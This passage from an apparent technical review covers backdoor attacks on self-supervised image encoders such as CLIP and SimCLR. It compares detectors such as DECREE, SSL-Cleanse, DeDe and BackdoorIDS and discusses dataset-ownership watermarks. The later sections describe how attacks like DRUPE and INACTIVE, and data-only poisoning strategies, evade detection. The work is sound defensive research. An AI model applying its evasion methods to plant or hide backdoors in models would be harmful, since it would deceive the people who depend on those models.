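For vectors of length 1, a similarity of 0.99 means a distance of about 0.14, whereas the triggered images in the CLIP models that Carlini and Terzis trained were about 0.66 apart. The difference is probably due to the type of attacker, because for image targets Feng and colleagues used BadEncoder, an attack in which the attacker controls training.

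DECREE doesn't know the trigger, so it optimizes a pattern t and a mask a. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of that pixel the pattern replaces:

$$x' = (1-a)\odot x + a\odot t$$

For a batch of N images and an encoder f, the search then solves

$$\min_{a,\,t}\; \|a\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q}\cos\big(f(x'_p), f(x'_q)\big) \ge 0.99$$

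The method looks for the smallest pattern that gives unrelated images nearly identical features. The 2023 paper defines its mask as the share of each pixel that is kept, but then minimizes the mask's size, which as written would favor the largest possible trigger. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) restates the method so that it minimizes the replaced area, as above.

A large enough pattern will make images cluster on any encoder, because covering every image completely makes them all identical. If a small pattern is enough, that is evidence of a backdoor. DECREE divides the sum of the mask's values by the number of pixels and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. For a 32 × 32 image, that means replacing fewer than about 102 pixels, roughly a 10 × 10 square.

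The pattern DECREE finds is often smaller than the real trigger. When the trigger was a 14 × 14 white square, which covers 19.1% of the image, the recovered pattern had a size of 0.049. Feng and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns only part of the trigger.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. It detected 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged two of the 111 clean ones. All three misses were CLIP encoders with captions about the word "one" as the target. They attribute these misses to the variety of captions, which gives triggered images several targets and makes the group less compact. The search took 15 to 20 seconds on CIFAR-10 encoders, and in one test 50 images worked about as well as 1,000.

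### Weaker backdoors and later attacks

These results apply mainly to strong backdoors. For image targets, Feng and colleagues included only encoders with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99%, which few data-poisoning attacks reach. In an appendix, they tested DECREE on three data-poisoning attacks. It detected CorruptEncoder, with a pattern size of about 0.08, but missed SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, both at about 0.23. SSL-Backdoor had an ASR below 10% in this test, so the encoder barely had a backdoor to detect. CTRL's trigger covers the whole image, while DECREE looks for small patches.

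The similarity requirement of 0.99 may be part of the problem. Carlini and Terzis's trigger gave an average similarity of 0.78, so even the exact trigger wouldn't have met the requirement. The search can find a stronger pattern than the one the attacker planted, which may be why DECREE still caught 33 of 36 CLIP encoders with caption targets. But a loose group gives the search less similarity to start from. Lowering the requirement might catch more weak backdoors but also flag more clean encoders.

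Several newer attacks evade DECREE. *DSBA* (2026) and *IPBA* (2025) report pattern sizes above 0.1 for their attacks, including 0.24 in one of DSBA's tests.

Some later comparisons are less informative about DECREE because they test it on identifying individual triggered images. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) scored each image by its distance from the pattern DECREE recovered. Against BadEncoder, the AUC was 0.36, worse than chance, even though DECREE had correctly flagged the encoder. A recovered pattern can reveal a backdoor without resembling the real trigger, so this AUC isn't good evidence that DECREE fails to detect backdoored encoders.

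### SSL-Cleanse searches cluster by cluster and repairs the encoder

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *SSL-Cleanse*, set out to catch the two attacks that DECREE missed. They put DECREE's accuracy on such attacks at about 50%, no better than guessing. Their method runs a separate search for each possible target:

1. It computes features for a set of unlabeled images and divides them into K clusters with k-means.
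2. For each cluster, it optimizes a trigger that makes images from other clusters resemble images in that cluster. One version of the search penalizes the trigger's area, which suits patches. Another penalizes its total strength, which suits faint patterns like CTRL's.
3. It compares the K triggers and flags the encoder if one is unusually small.

For a trigger of size $s_i$, the test for an outlier is

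$$\frac{|s_i - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\;\mathrm{median}_j\,|s_j - \mathrm{median}(s)|} > 2$$

The denominator estimates the standard deviation in a way that one extreme value can't distort.

DECREE needs a small pattern that makes the triggered group very compact, wherever the group lies, while SSL-Cleanse needs one that moves images toward a natural cluster, even if they don't become nearly identical. SSL-Cleanse should therefore do better when triggered images mix loosely with the target class, and worse when they form a tight group far from every class. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction directly.

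Detection depends heavily on the number of clusters, K. A standard method for choosing K found only 20 clusters in ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes. Zheng and colleagues averaged the clustering scores of neighboring values of K to reduce noise, and got 100. They report that detection accuracy improved by 30%, to 80%.

Across 1,200 encoders, half of them backdoored with SSL-Backdoor or CTRL, SSL-Cleanse classified 81.3% correctly. On ImageNet-100, it detected 239 of 300 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 46 of 300 clean ones. At those rates, if one in 100 published encoders had a backdoor, only about one in 20 flagged encoders would have one. SSL-Cleanse is therefore more useful for choosing which encoders to investigate than for accusing a publisher.

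Some false alarms may come from real features of a clean model rather than statistical accidents. *Assimilation Matters* (2025), which studies the text encoders of models like CLIP, reports that clean models can contain natural features that behave like backdoors. If image encoders have them too, a trigger search could correctly find a small, powerful pattern that no attacker planted.

SSL-Cleanse can also use a recovered trigger to repair the encoder. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder and trains a second copy. For each clean image, it makes two augmented views and, half the time, adds a trigger recovered from another cluster to one of them. It trains the second copy to give that view the same features that the frozen copy gives the other, clean view. This moves the features of a frog image with the trigger back toward those of ordinary frog images, which DIFT's fine-tuning loss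 can't do on its own.

The table shows the results for SimCLR:

| Dataset and attack | ASR before → after | Clean accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SSL-Backdoor | 42.2% → 0.6% | 84.9% → 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CTRL | 81.8% → 1.2% | 80.7% → 79.6% |
| ImageNet-100, SSL-Backdoor | 31.9% → 0.6% | 60.2% → 58.6% |
| ImageNet-100, CTRL | 45.0% → 0.3% | 52.9% → 51.0% |

Detection took about 20 minutes, and the repair took about seven more. But the repair needs a recovered trigger, so it can't help with the 61 backdoored ImageNet-100 encoders that the detector missed.

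### DeDe checks whether the features still describe the image

DeDe checks each image as a user feeds it to the encoder. Hou and colleagues train a decoder to reconstruct images from their features. If a trigger makes the encoder give a cat image the features of an airplane, the decoder should produce an image unlike the original.

Compactness makes such a mismatch unavoidable. Suppose that the encoder gives a set of different triggered images exactly the same feature vector e\*. A decoder g that sees only the features must return the same picture for all of them, so its average squared error satisfies

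$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - g(e^*)\|^2 \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the images. No decoder can do better than returning that average.

DeDe doesn't need triggered images to form a tight group. Triggered cat images spread throughout the airplane class would also have features that no longer describe them. DeDe might therefore work against attacks such as DRUPE, which makes the features of triggered images harder to distinguish from those of clean images.

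Features omit many details even for clean images, so during training DeDe gives the decoder 10% of the image along with the features. At test time it provides only 1% of the image, which forces the decoder to rely more on the features. DeDe flags an image if the squared reconstruction error exceeds 1.5 times the average training error.

Hou and colleagues tested DeDe on image sets in which half the images carried the trigger. They trained the decoder either on data from the dataset used in the attack (CIFAR-10 or ImageNet) or on an outside dataset, STL-10:

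| Attack | AUC, attack's dataset | AUC, STL-10 | ASR without → with DeDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.981 | 0.993 | 100% → 1.3% |
| CTRL | 0.912 | 0.911 | 95.4% → 4.8% |
| DRUPE | 0.997 | 0.976 | 100% → 2.1% |
| CLIP attack by Carlini and Terzis | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% → 0.0% |
| BadCLIP (optimized trigger for CLIP) | 0.925 | 0.798 | 98.3% → 30.5% |

The last column is for CIFAR-10 classifiers whose labeled training data also contained 1% triggered images. DeDe filtered both the training and the test images.

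The reported error rates are probably optimistic for everyday use. With a decoder trained on the attack's dataset, the detection and false-positive rates add up to almost exactly 100% for every attack, such as 87.2% and 12.8% for CTRL. This happens when the threshold flags half the images, which is the true share of triggered images in these tests. A user wouldn't know that share. When Hou and colleagues reduced the triggered images to 1% of 10,000, DeDe caught 90% of CTRL's triggered images but also flagged 19.3% of the clean ones, which is about 1,900 false alarms for 90 correct detections.

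DeDe also needed special preparation for CTRL, whose triggered images lie outside the region that ordinary images occupy. Hou and colleagues defined this outer region as vectors longer than 99% of the others and filled it with features of random noise. They also hid less of each image during training. A defender who didn't know the attack might not make these changes. Their definition of the outer region supports the suspicion, raised by DIFT's distances, that CTRL's trigger lengthens feature vectors as well as changing their direction.

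### DeDe on harder images

Two teams retested DeDe in 2026 and got much weaker results. In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained DeDe's decoder on STL-10. DeDe caught 89.0% of BadEncoder's triggered images, but only 55.1% of BadCLIP's on a vision transformer. Against BadVision, an attack on the image encoder of the chatbot model LLaVA-1.5, it caught 7.0% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 29.7% of clean ones.

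*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) found that DeDe ranked triggered images little better than chance under four of seven attacks. The paper attributes this to its larger 224 × 224 images, which are harder to reconstruct pixel by pixel. Hou and colleagues also used images of that size with CLIP, but at least some were enlarged from smaller pictures and had little fine detail.

DEFUSE also uses reconstruction but doesn't require the pixels to match. It fine-tunes a pretrained image generator to produce an image from the encoder's features. It then compares this image with the original using DINOv2, a separate encoder, so a dog in a different pose can still count as a good match. When half the images were triggered, its area under the precision-recall curve ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 across the seven attacks, compared with about 0.5 by chance. When only 1% of the images carried the trigger,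 detection generally failed. The only exceptions were DEFUSE and the CLIP density detector, and only against the basic CLIP attack.

BackdoorIDS uses the grouping to test a single image, without extra data or a decoder. It divides the image into 256 patches and covers them one by one in random order, computing the features after each step. If the image is clean, its features change gradually. The trigger determines a triggered image's features, so they barely change until enough of the trigger is covered, and then they jump.

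BackdoorIDS detects the jump by running DBSCAN on the features from the first three-quarters of the sequence. It sets DBSCAN's radius to a multiple of the average distance among the first five feature vectors. For a triggered image, those five are very close together, so the radius is small and the later jump splits the sequence into separate clusters. BackdoorIDS flags any image whose features form more than one cluster.

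The defense caught 97.0% of BadVision's triggered images and 82.8% to 95.8% of those from the other attacks, but it also flagged 17% to 28% of clean images. If each flagged image counts as a classification error, clean accuracy under BadEncoder falls from 79.1% to 65.7%. If attacks were rare, users would lose a lot of accuracy for little protection.

### Using the group to prove that a model trained on a dataset

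A dataset owner can plant a trigger deliberately and use the resulting group as a watermark. Dai and colleagues propose this as a way to show that someone trained a model on the owner's images without permission. Because the owner already knows the trigger, they don't have to search for it or require a similarity of 0.99, and a much weaker grouping could be enough.

The owner sends the suspect model clean images from several non-target classes, then the same images with the trigger. The test statistic is the similarity gap, the increase in average similarity when the trigger is present. Dai and colleagues compute it from whichever output the owner can obtain:

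- **Features.** If the model returns feature vectors, the gap measures the grouping directly.
- **Soft labels.** If a classifier returns a probability for each class, the owner compares these lists of probabilities.
- **Hard labels.** If it returns only a class name, two outputs have a similarity of 1 when the names match and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is then the share of image pairs with the same label.

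Hard labels discard much of the evidence. Triggered images can move much closer together without changing class, and the gap computed from hard labels then stays at zero.

The owner sets a threshold τ for the gap and uses a one-sample t-test to check whether the suspect's gap is significantly above it. With r measurements that have mean $\bar{\Delta}$ and standard deviation s, the statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{\Delta} - \tau}{s/\sqrt{r}}$$

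If the p-value is below 0.05, Dai and colleagues conclude that the model was trained on the dataset. The measurements should come from separate batches of images, because pairs that share an image aren't independent.

A low p-value can't make up for a badly chosen threshold, because the test accounts for variation between images but not between models trained without the watermark. On ImageNet-100, Dai and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.10 to 0.12 for BLTO's trigger at the feature level. A SimCLR encoder trained without the watermark had a gap of 0.119, while a MoCo v2 encoder trained on the watermarked data had a gap of 0.110. If the owner used τ = 0.10 and took 20 measurements with a standard deviation of 0.03, the p-value would be about 0.005 for the SimCLR encoder and 0.08 for the MoCo v2 encoder, so the owner would accuse the wrong developer.

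### The error rates rest on 16 models

For each trigger, dataset and type of output, Dai and colleagues tested four models trained on the watermarked data and 12 trained on other datasets. Their published gaps show how many of the four an owner could identify with a threshold just high enough to clear all 12 innocent models:

| Trigger | Watermarked dataset | Features | Soft labels | Hard labels |
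|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| BLTO | CIFAR-10 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Noisy Alignment | CIFAR-10 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| BLTO | ImageNet-100 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Noisy Alignment | ImageNet-100 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

These counts compare each gap with the threshold and leave out the t-test. They are also optimistic, because the thresholds come from the same models used to evaluate them. The range of thresholds that work varies widely. For Noisy Alignment's soft labels on CIFAR-10, any threshold from 0.10 to 0.35 separates the two groups, but for BLTO's hard labels the threshold has to lie between 0.111 and 0.114.

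The thresholds that Dai and colleagues recommend don't always match the gaps they report. They describe the true-positive rate for BLTO on CIFAR-10 as perfect up to a threshold of about 0.14 for both features and soft labels. The soft-label gaps are consistent with this, but the feature gap on MoCo v2 was only 0.074, so a threshold of 0.14 would miss that model.

Even a perfect score on 16 models leaves a lot of uncertainty. The test produced no false positives among 12 innocent models and caught all four guilty ones, but at 95% confidence, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 22% and the true detection rate as low as 47%. These bounds treat the models as random samples of those an owner might face, which is a generous assumption because the tested models come from only four training methods.

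The choice of innocent models matters too. A developer accused of using the watermarked CIFAR-10 might have trained on an ordinary copy, but none of the innocent models in that test did. This is a particular concern with BLTO, because an innocent encoder could show a large gap if BLTO's triggers usually fool clean CIFAR-10 encoders, as the Noisy Alignment paper reports. Testing encoders trained on clean copies of the same dataset would show whether this happens.

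### Whether the watermark survives fine-tuning and filtering

A developer may fine-tune a stolen encoder for another task before releasing it. Dai and colleagues trained encoders on watermarked CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned them on clean labeled images from STL-10 or ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The soft-label gaps below are for SimCLR:

| Trigger | Fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | On STL-10 | On ImageNette |
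|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 0.060 | 0.096 | 0.201 |
| CTRL | 0.309 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| BLTO | 0.171 | 0.304 | 0.328 |
| Noisy Alignment | 0.803 | 0.834 | 0.424 |

BLTO's gap grew on both new tasks with all four training methods, while CTRL's usually shrank sharply. Dai and colleagues suggest that BLTO ties its trigger closely to real features of the target class, which fine-tuning preserves. However, they don't report results for models without a backdoor fine-tuned the same way. A new task can also change how similar the outputs are for inputs without the trigger, so a larger gap isn't necessarily stronger evidence.

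Filtering the dataset before training is a more basic threat. The watermarked images are poisoned images, and a density filter such as DBSCAN can't distinguish them from malicious ones. A developer who filtered the data for security could therefore accidentally erase most of the owner's evidence, and a thief could do it on purpose.

Some of the watermark signal might survive a cluster filter, because the images that DBSCAN missed at its looser setting were enough to keep CTRL's backdoor partly working. An ownership test can also work with a weaker effect than an attack needs. Dai and colleagues didn't test their watermarks against a cluster filter, so it is unclear how many watermarked images would have to remain for the ownership test to work.

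Owners can't easily avoid this conflict by choosing a stronger watermark. Noisy Alignment gives the largest gaps, but its images are the easiest to spot. Its CIFAR-10 images scored 0.12 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical to the original, compared with about 0.95 for CTRL and BLTO. Planting fewer images would make the group harder to find, but would probably also shrink the gap.

A developer could also remove the evidence after training. SSL-Cleanse's repair trains the encoder to produce the same features for an image with and without the trigger, which would bring the similarity gap close to zero if the search recovered the owner's trigger. A company that offers its model only through an online service could use a detector such as BackdoorIDS to refuse the owner's triggered queries.

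## Can attackers hide the group, and at what cost?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that any search for backdoored images has to assume something about the data or the attack. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Attackers who control training can spread out the triggered images and lose very little attack strength. There is much less evidence that attackers who can only add data to a contrastive training set can do the same.

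### The supervised precedent

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) showed that an attacker who only supplies data can largely prevent poisoned and clean images from separating. The paper starts from two explanations for why separation is so common in supervised learning. The network may respond so strongly to the trigger that this outweighs its response to the rest of the image, or it may learn the trigger as a shortcut and ignore the rest.

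Both explanations suggest that an attacker could hide the group by making the trigger an unreliable predictor of the label. In these attacks, some triggered images keep their correct labels, so the network has to use the trigger and the image content together to fit the data. This also weakens the backdoor, so the attacker compensates by putting weaker, more varied versions of the trigger in the training images and saving the full version for test time.

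Qi and colleagues tested two such attacks on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabeled images each. SPECTRE was the strongest of the four detectors they tried:

| Attack | ASR without defense | Poisoned images SPECTRE removed | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.8% |
| Blend (faint overlay) | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Adaptive version of Blend | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
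| Adaptive patch attack | 97.5% | 0.0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned images from each of the six older attacks in the comparison. Activation clustering and SCAn found none of those from the two adaptive attacks. Clean accuracy stayed within half a point of the 92.0% that a network trained without poison reached.

The attack weakens as more triggered images keep their correct labels. With none, the adaptive version of Blend had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89.0%, and SPECTRE removed 67.3% of its poisoned images. With 200, SPECTRE removed none and the ASR was 74.1%. Increasing the number to 450 only lowered the ASR further, to 56.5%.

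Both attacks became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues used 1,000 mislabeled images, because the network learned a strong response to the trigger anyway. With 150, they could still find a difference between poisoned and clean images by fitting a linear boundary with knowledge of which images were poisoned.

These attacks rely on leaving labels correct, so they don't transfer directly to encoders trained on images alone, which use no labels. They also target detectors that look for a gap within a class, so they may not evade a density filter.

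### Attackers who control training

An attacker who trains the encoder can shape the group directly. *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, by Tao, Wang and colleagues, begins with BadEncoder, which pulls all triggered images toward a few reference images of the target class.

Their own attack, DRUPE, has two extra goals. It reduces isolation by bringing the overall distribution of triggered features close to that of clean features, and it reduces compactness by spreading the triggered images over a wider part of the target class.

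Tao and colleagues also adapted two attacks from supervised learning, WB and AdvEmbed, which pursue only the first goal. The table compares all four attacks on encoders trained on CIFAR-10, with classifiers that recognize traffic signs. To measure distance from clean data, Tao and colleagues project the features onto random lines, compare the triggered and clean distributions along each line, and divide the result by the spread of the clean features.

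| Attack | ASR | Clean accuracy | Similarity among triggered images | Distance from clean data | Beatrix accuracy | Backdoored encoders DECREE detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.3% | 81.0% | 0.99 | 12.95 | 97.0% | 10 of 10 |
| WB | 98.6% | 79.9% | 0.97 | 1.98 | 53.2% | 10 of 10 |
| AdvEmbed | 94.9% | 77.6% | 0.98 | 2.67 | 47.4% | 10 of 10 |
| DRUPE | 97.2% | 80.4% | 0.34 | 0.92 | 51.7% | 0 of 10 |

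Beatrix looks for images with abnormal features. Half of its test images carried the trigger, so 50% accuracy is chance. It failed against WB and AdvEmbed, whose triggered images still had almost identical features but lay much nearer the clean data. DECREE searches for a small pattern that gives different images similar features, and it failed only when the triggered images no longer formed a compact group. To evade both detectors, an attacker therefore has to move the group nearer the clean data and make it less compact.

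Hiding the group only slightly reduced attack success and clean accuracy in these tests. Across nine combinations of datasets, DRUPE's average ASR was 97.7%, compared with 99.0% for BadEncoder, and its clean accuracy was 0.8 points lower. The drop in ASR was larger on CLIP, from 99.5% to 91.4%. In one test, retraining the whole network instead of just adding a classifier reduced DRUPE's ASR from 96.7% to 48.6%. Tao and colleagues don't report a comparable figure for BadEncoder, so it is unclear whether hiding the group made the backdoor less resistant to retraining.

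According to Tao and colleagues, pushing triggered images apart works badly on its own because it also pushes them away from the reference images. DRUPE avoids much of this conflict by first spreading out the targets. It creates many altered copies of the reference images, keeps the copies of different references apart, and draws each triggered image to the nearest copy.

### What remains of DRUPE's group

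A low average similarity doesn't rule out small, dense groups. DRUPE used three reference images, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that triggered images near the same reference may be very similar. If the triggered images split equally among the three, about a third of all pairs would share a reference. If the other pairs were only as similar as clean images (0.23), the pairs sharing a reference would need an average similarity of 0.56 to produce the overall 0.34. Groups with that average would be much looser than BadEncoder's but could be tighter than a natural class.

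Tao and colleagues' tests suggest that such local groups exist. They ran DECREE on sets of images, varying the share whose triggered versions lay near the same reference. DECREE detected none of the ten backdoored encoders when the share was 40%, two when it was 60%, and nine when it was 80%.

They argue that a defender is very unlikely to find such a set by chance. If the search needs 15 images that share one of three references, the probability that 15 random images qualify is about

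$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{14} \approx 2 \times 10^{-7}$$

However, this calculation applies only to a defender who picks the images at random. Tao and colleagues also tried grouping clean images into three clusters first, which raised DECREE's accuracy only from 50% to 60%. DECREE averages similarity over all pairs, so images near different references lower a candidate trigger's score. A defender could instead score each image's similarity to its few nearest triggered neighbors. This wouldn't require knowing which reference each image belongs to, although it might flag more clean encoders.

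Tao and colleagues didn't report k-distances or run DBSCAN, so DRUPE's success against DECREE isn't evidence that it would evade a density search. DRUPE also doesn't evade every detector, since DeDe detected its triggered images almost perfectly. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested MMBD, a detector for backdoored classifiers, on five classifiers built on DRUPE encoders. The original MMBD had a detection accuracy of 4%, and the paper's modified version reached 60%.

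### Hiding the trigger is a different task

*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* introduces INACTIVE, an attack designed mainly to hide the trigger from people. Faint triggers designed for supervised learning work poorly on contrastive encoders. The paper's explanation is that these triggers resemble ordinary augmentations.

A simple theorem supports the explanation. Suppose an encoder gives any two augmented views of an image exactly the same features. If applying the trigger is one of those augmentations, a triggered image has the same features as an ordinary view of the same image. No classifier built on the encoder can classify the two differently, so a backdoor is impossible. Real encoders match views only approximately, but a trigger close to the augmentations should still be hard to learn.

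INACTIVE therefore trains a trigger to differ from the augmentations, mainly in color, while keeping the change hard to see. The attacker also trains the encoder to align triggered images with references from the target class. The ASR averaged 99.1% over six dataset combinations, compared with 10.9% when BadEncoder used WaNet, an older invisible trigger. Clean accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 73.0% without an attack.

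Beatrix detected none of 500 triggered images on one INACTIVE encoder and five of 500 on another. DECREE detected none of the six encoders, because the patterns it recovered covered 0.15 to 0.39 of the image, above its limit of 0.1. DECREE is designed to find a small patch, while INACTIVE changes the whole image, so DECREE's failure isn't evidence that the triggered images are spread out. The INACTIVE paper doesn't report how tightly they cluster. Aligning them all with a few references should, if anything, draw them together, as it does in BadEncoder.

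The paper also reports that ASSET caught only 7.1% of the poisoned images. Every training image in that test carried the trigger, but ASSET is meant to separate a few poisoned images from a clean majority. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well ASSET works at realistic poisoning rates.

### Does a working backdoor need a compact group?

Some compactness may be unavoidable. The trigger has to send images of every class to one decision region, so their features must have something in common.

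However, that region can be very wide. With ten classes, whether the classifier picks "truck" depends only on the differences between the truck weights and the other nine sets of weights. These differences span at most nine directions. If the features have 512 dimensions, as in DRUPE's main experiments, the features of triggered images can vary freely in at least 503 other directions without changing the predicted class.

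The trigger doesn't even have to bring images closer together. Suppose that it adds the same vector v to the features of every image. The distance between two triggered images is then

$$\|(f(x)+v)-(f(y)+v)\| = \|f(x)-f(y)\|$$

which is exactly their distance without the trigger. The classifier labels all of them "truck" if, for every other class k,

$$(w_{\text{truck}}-w_k)\cdot v > \max_x\left[(w_k-w_{\text{truck}})\cdot f(x)+b_k-b_{\text{truck}}\right]$$

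The right side is the largest lead class k has over "truck" for any image without the trigger. A long enough v in a suitable direction meets this condition for every class.

A detector could still find such a group, because a long v could move it far from the clean images. The group could also look compact to a detector that uses cosine similarity, which ignores length. For example, if clean features have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3, and v has length 1 and is orthogonal to them, adding v raises the similarity of two triggered images to (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65. A detector's result can therefore depend on whether it first scales the features to the same length.

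This example shows what the classifier permits, which may differ from what training produces. Attackers have reasons to keep the group fairly close together. They usually don't know which classifier will be used later, and images near the edge of the truck region under one classifier may fall outside it under another, so aiming near typical trucks is safer. When Tao and colleagues chose three atypical reference images, DRUPE's ASR dropped to nearly 70%.

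Natural classes are also fairly compact, so even triggered images that imitated trucks perfectly would usually be more similar to one another than random images from ten classes are. Tests that compare triggered images with a mixture of classes, such as the backdoor z-score and the similarity gap, would probably still detect the difference. Across the nine combinations, DRUPE's triggered images had an average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.31 for clean images. But in CLIP, DRUPE's triggered images were slightly less similar to one another than clean images were (0.73 versus 0.75), and the attack still succeeded 91.4% of the time.

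A backdoor can therefore work even if triggered images cluster no more tightly than a natural class. BadEncoder produces near-identical features because it maps triggered images to a few points, but Tao and colleagues found that a wider target works almost as well.

### What is left to an attacker who can only add data

An attacker who only supplies images can't directly make the encoder spread them out, and has to rely on how the victim's training responds to the data. There are four obvious ways to make the group harder to find.

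One way to hide the group is to poison fewer images. In the supervised tests by Qi and colleagues, cutting ordinary Blend from 150 poisoned images to 50 lowered its attack success rate from 89.0% to 69.7%, and SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of those 50 images. The loss can be much larger in contrastive learning, where CTRL lost most of its strength on SimCLR at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, that rate is still 50 poisoned images, more than the 30 neighbors DBSCAN required at its more sensitive setting, so a filter might still catch them. In CLIP, a smaller group would also look sparser within each batch, and the density detector used there flags sparse samples.

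An attacker could use several triggers to split one large group into many small ones. Dividing 500 poisoned images among 20 triggers, for example, would leave only 25 in each group. But each trigger would then appear in only 0.05% of the data, and CTRL had already lost most of its strength at 0.1%. The attack would probably work only if the encoder learned something that the triggers share. Chen and colleagues planted several triggers in one encoder, but each had its own target class. No one seems to have published a test of many small groups aimed at the same class in contrastive learning.

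A weaker trigger could in principle hide the group. A dataset filter examines only the training images, so the attacker could use a faint trigger in those and a stronger one at test time. In the mixing model, a small trigger weight barely raises the similarity between poisoned images. However, an encoder may never learn such a faint trigger, and Li and colleagues found that CTRL failed when its trigger was too weak.

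The supervised evidence is also modest. With weaker, varied triggers alone, Blend's ASR was still 89.0%, and SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poisoned images instead of 96.4%. Retraining on the filtered data still cut the ASR to 9.1%. Much of the group's concealment came from the correctly labeled images, which have no equivalent in image-only contrastive learning.

The best available evidence that attackers can hide the group comes from the fourth approach, placing it deeper in the target class. BLTO optimizes its trigger for this. In Dai and colleagues' comparison on SimCLR with CIFAR-10, BLTO's similarity gap was less than a quarter of Noisy Alignment's, but its ASR was only about ten points lower. High attack success therefore doesn't require an especially large rise in similarity.

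If BLTO's triggers also fool clean encoders, as Chen and colleagues report, the victim's encoder may not need to learn a new response to draw the images together. BLTO is somewhat weaker on larger images, and its changes are easier to see. Dai and colleagues measured a structural similarity of 0.83 between original and altered images on ImageNet-100, compared with 0.95 on CIFAR-10. They didn't measure nearest-neighbor distances, so a density filter might still find a dense pocket that doesn't show up in the average similarity.

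An attacker who wants to misdirect only a few particular images doesn't need a group. PoisonedEncoder joins each of those images to images of the target class and, in its original form, needs no shared trigger. However, the attacker can't then misdirect arbitrary images. When Dai and colleagues tested PoisonedEncoder as a general backdoor, its ASR never exceeded the 10% expected by chance, which they attribute to the clean truck images already in the training data.

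### Have density-based defenses faced these attacks?

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defenses and found that only about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defense. Only nine of the papers reported how stealthy the attacks in their tests were. It recommends testing against attacks that are hidden in different ways, since an attack can be invisible in the image but obvious in the features, or the reverse.

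None of the attacks in DIFT's main published tests is designed to lower the density of the poisoned group. Zhu and colleagues leave defenses against attacks like DRUPE and BadEncoder to future work. Those attacks wouldn't test DIFT directly, because the attacker releases a finished encoder and the defender can't filter the training data. A direct test would use an attack such as BLTO, with an added goal of spreading out the poisoned images, and report both DIFT's detection rate and the attack's success rate.

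The CLIP density detector has been tested against one obvious countermeasure, a larger group of poisoned images, and it still worked once the defender searched for more neighbors. The test did not include an attack optimized against the density score.

Newer attacks can defeat a density detector even if they weren't designed to. In their tests of DEFUSE, Chen and colleagues included a detector they call DBCL, which appears to be the same CLIP density detector. DBCL worked well against the basic CLIP attack but much worse against the others.

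Some attackers have reasons to avoid dense regions rather than hide in them. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) places the backdoor where clean images are scarce, so that fine-tuning on clean data barely affects it. The paper reports that the backdoor survives fine-tuning and pruning better than earlier attacks do. An outlier detector might find such an isolated backdoor more easily, so an attacker may have to choose between a backdoor that survives repair and one that avoids detection.
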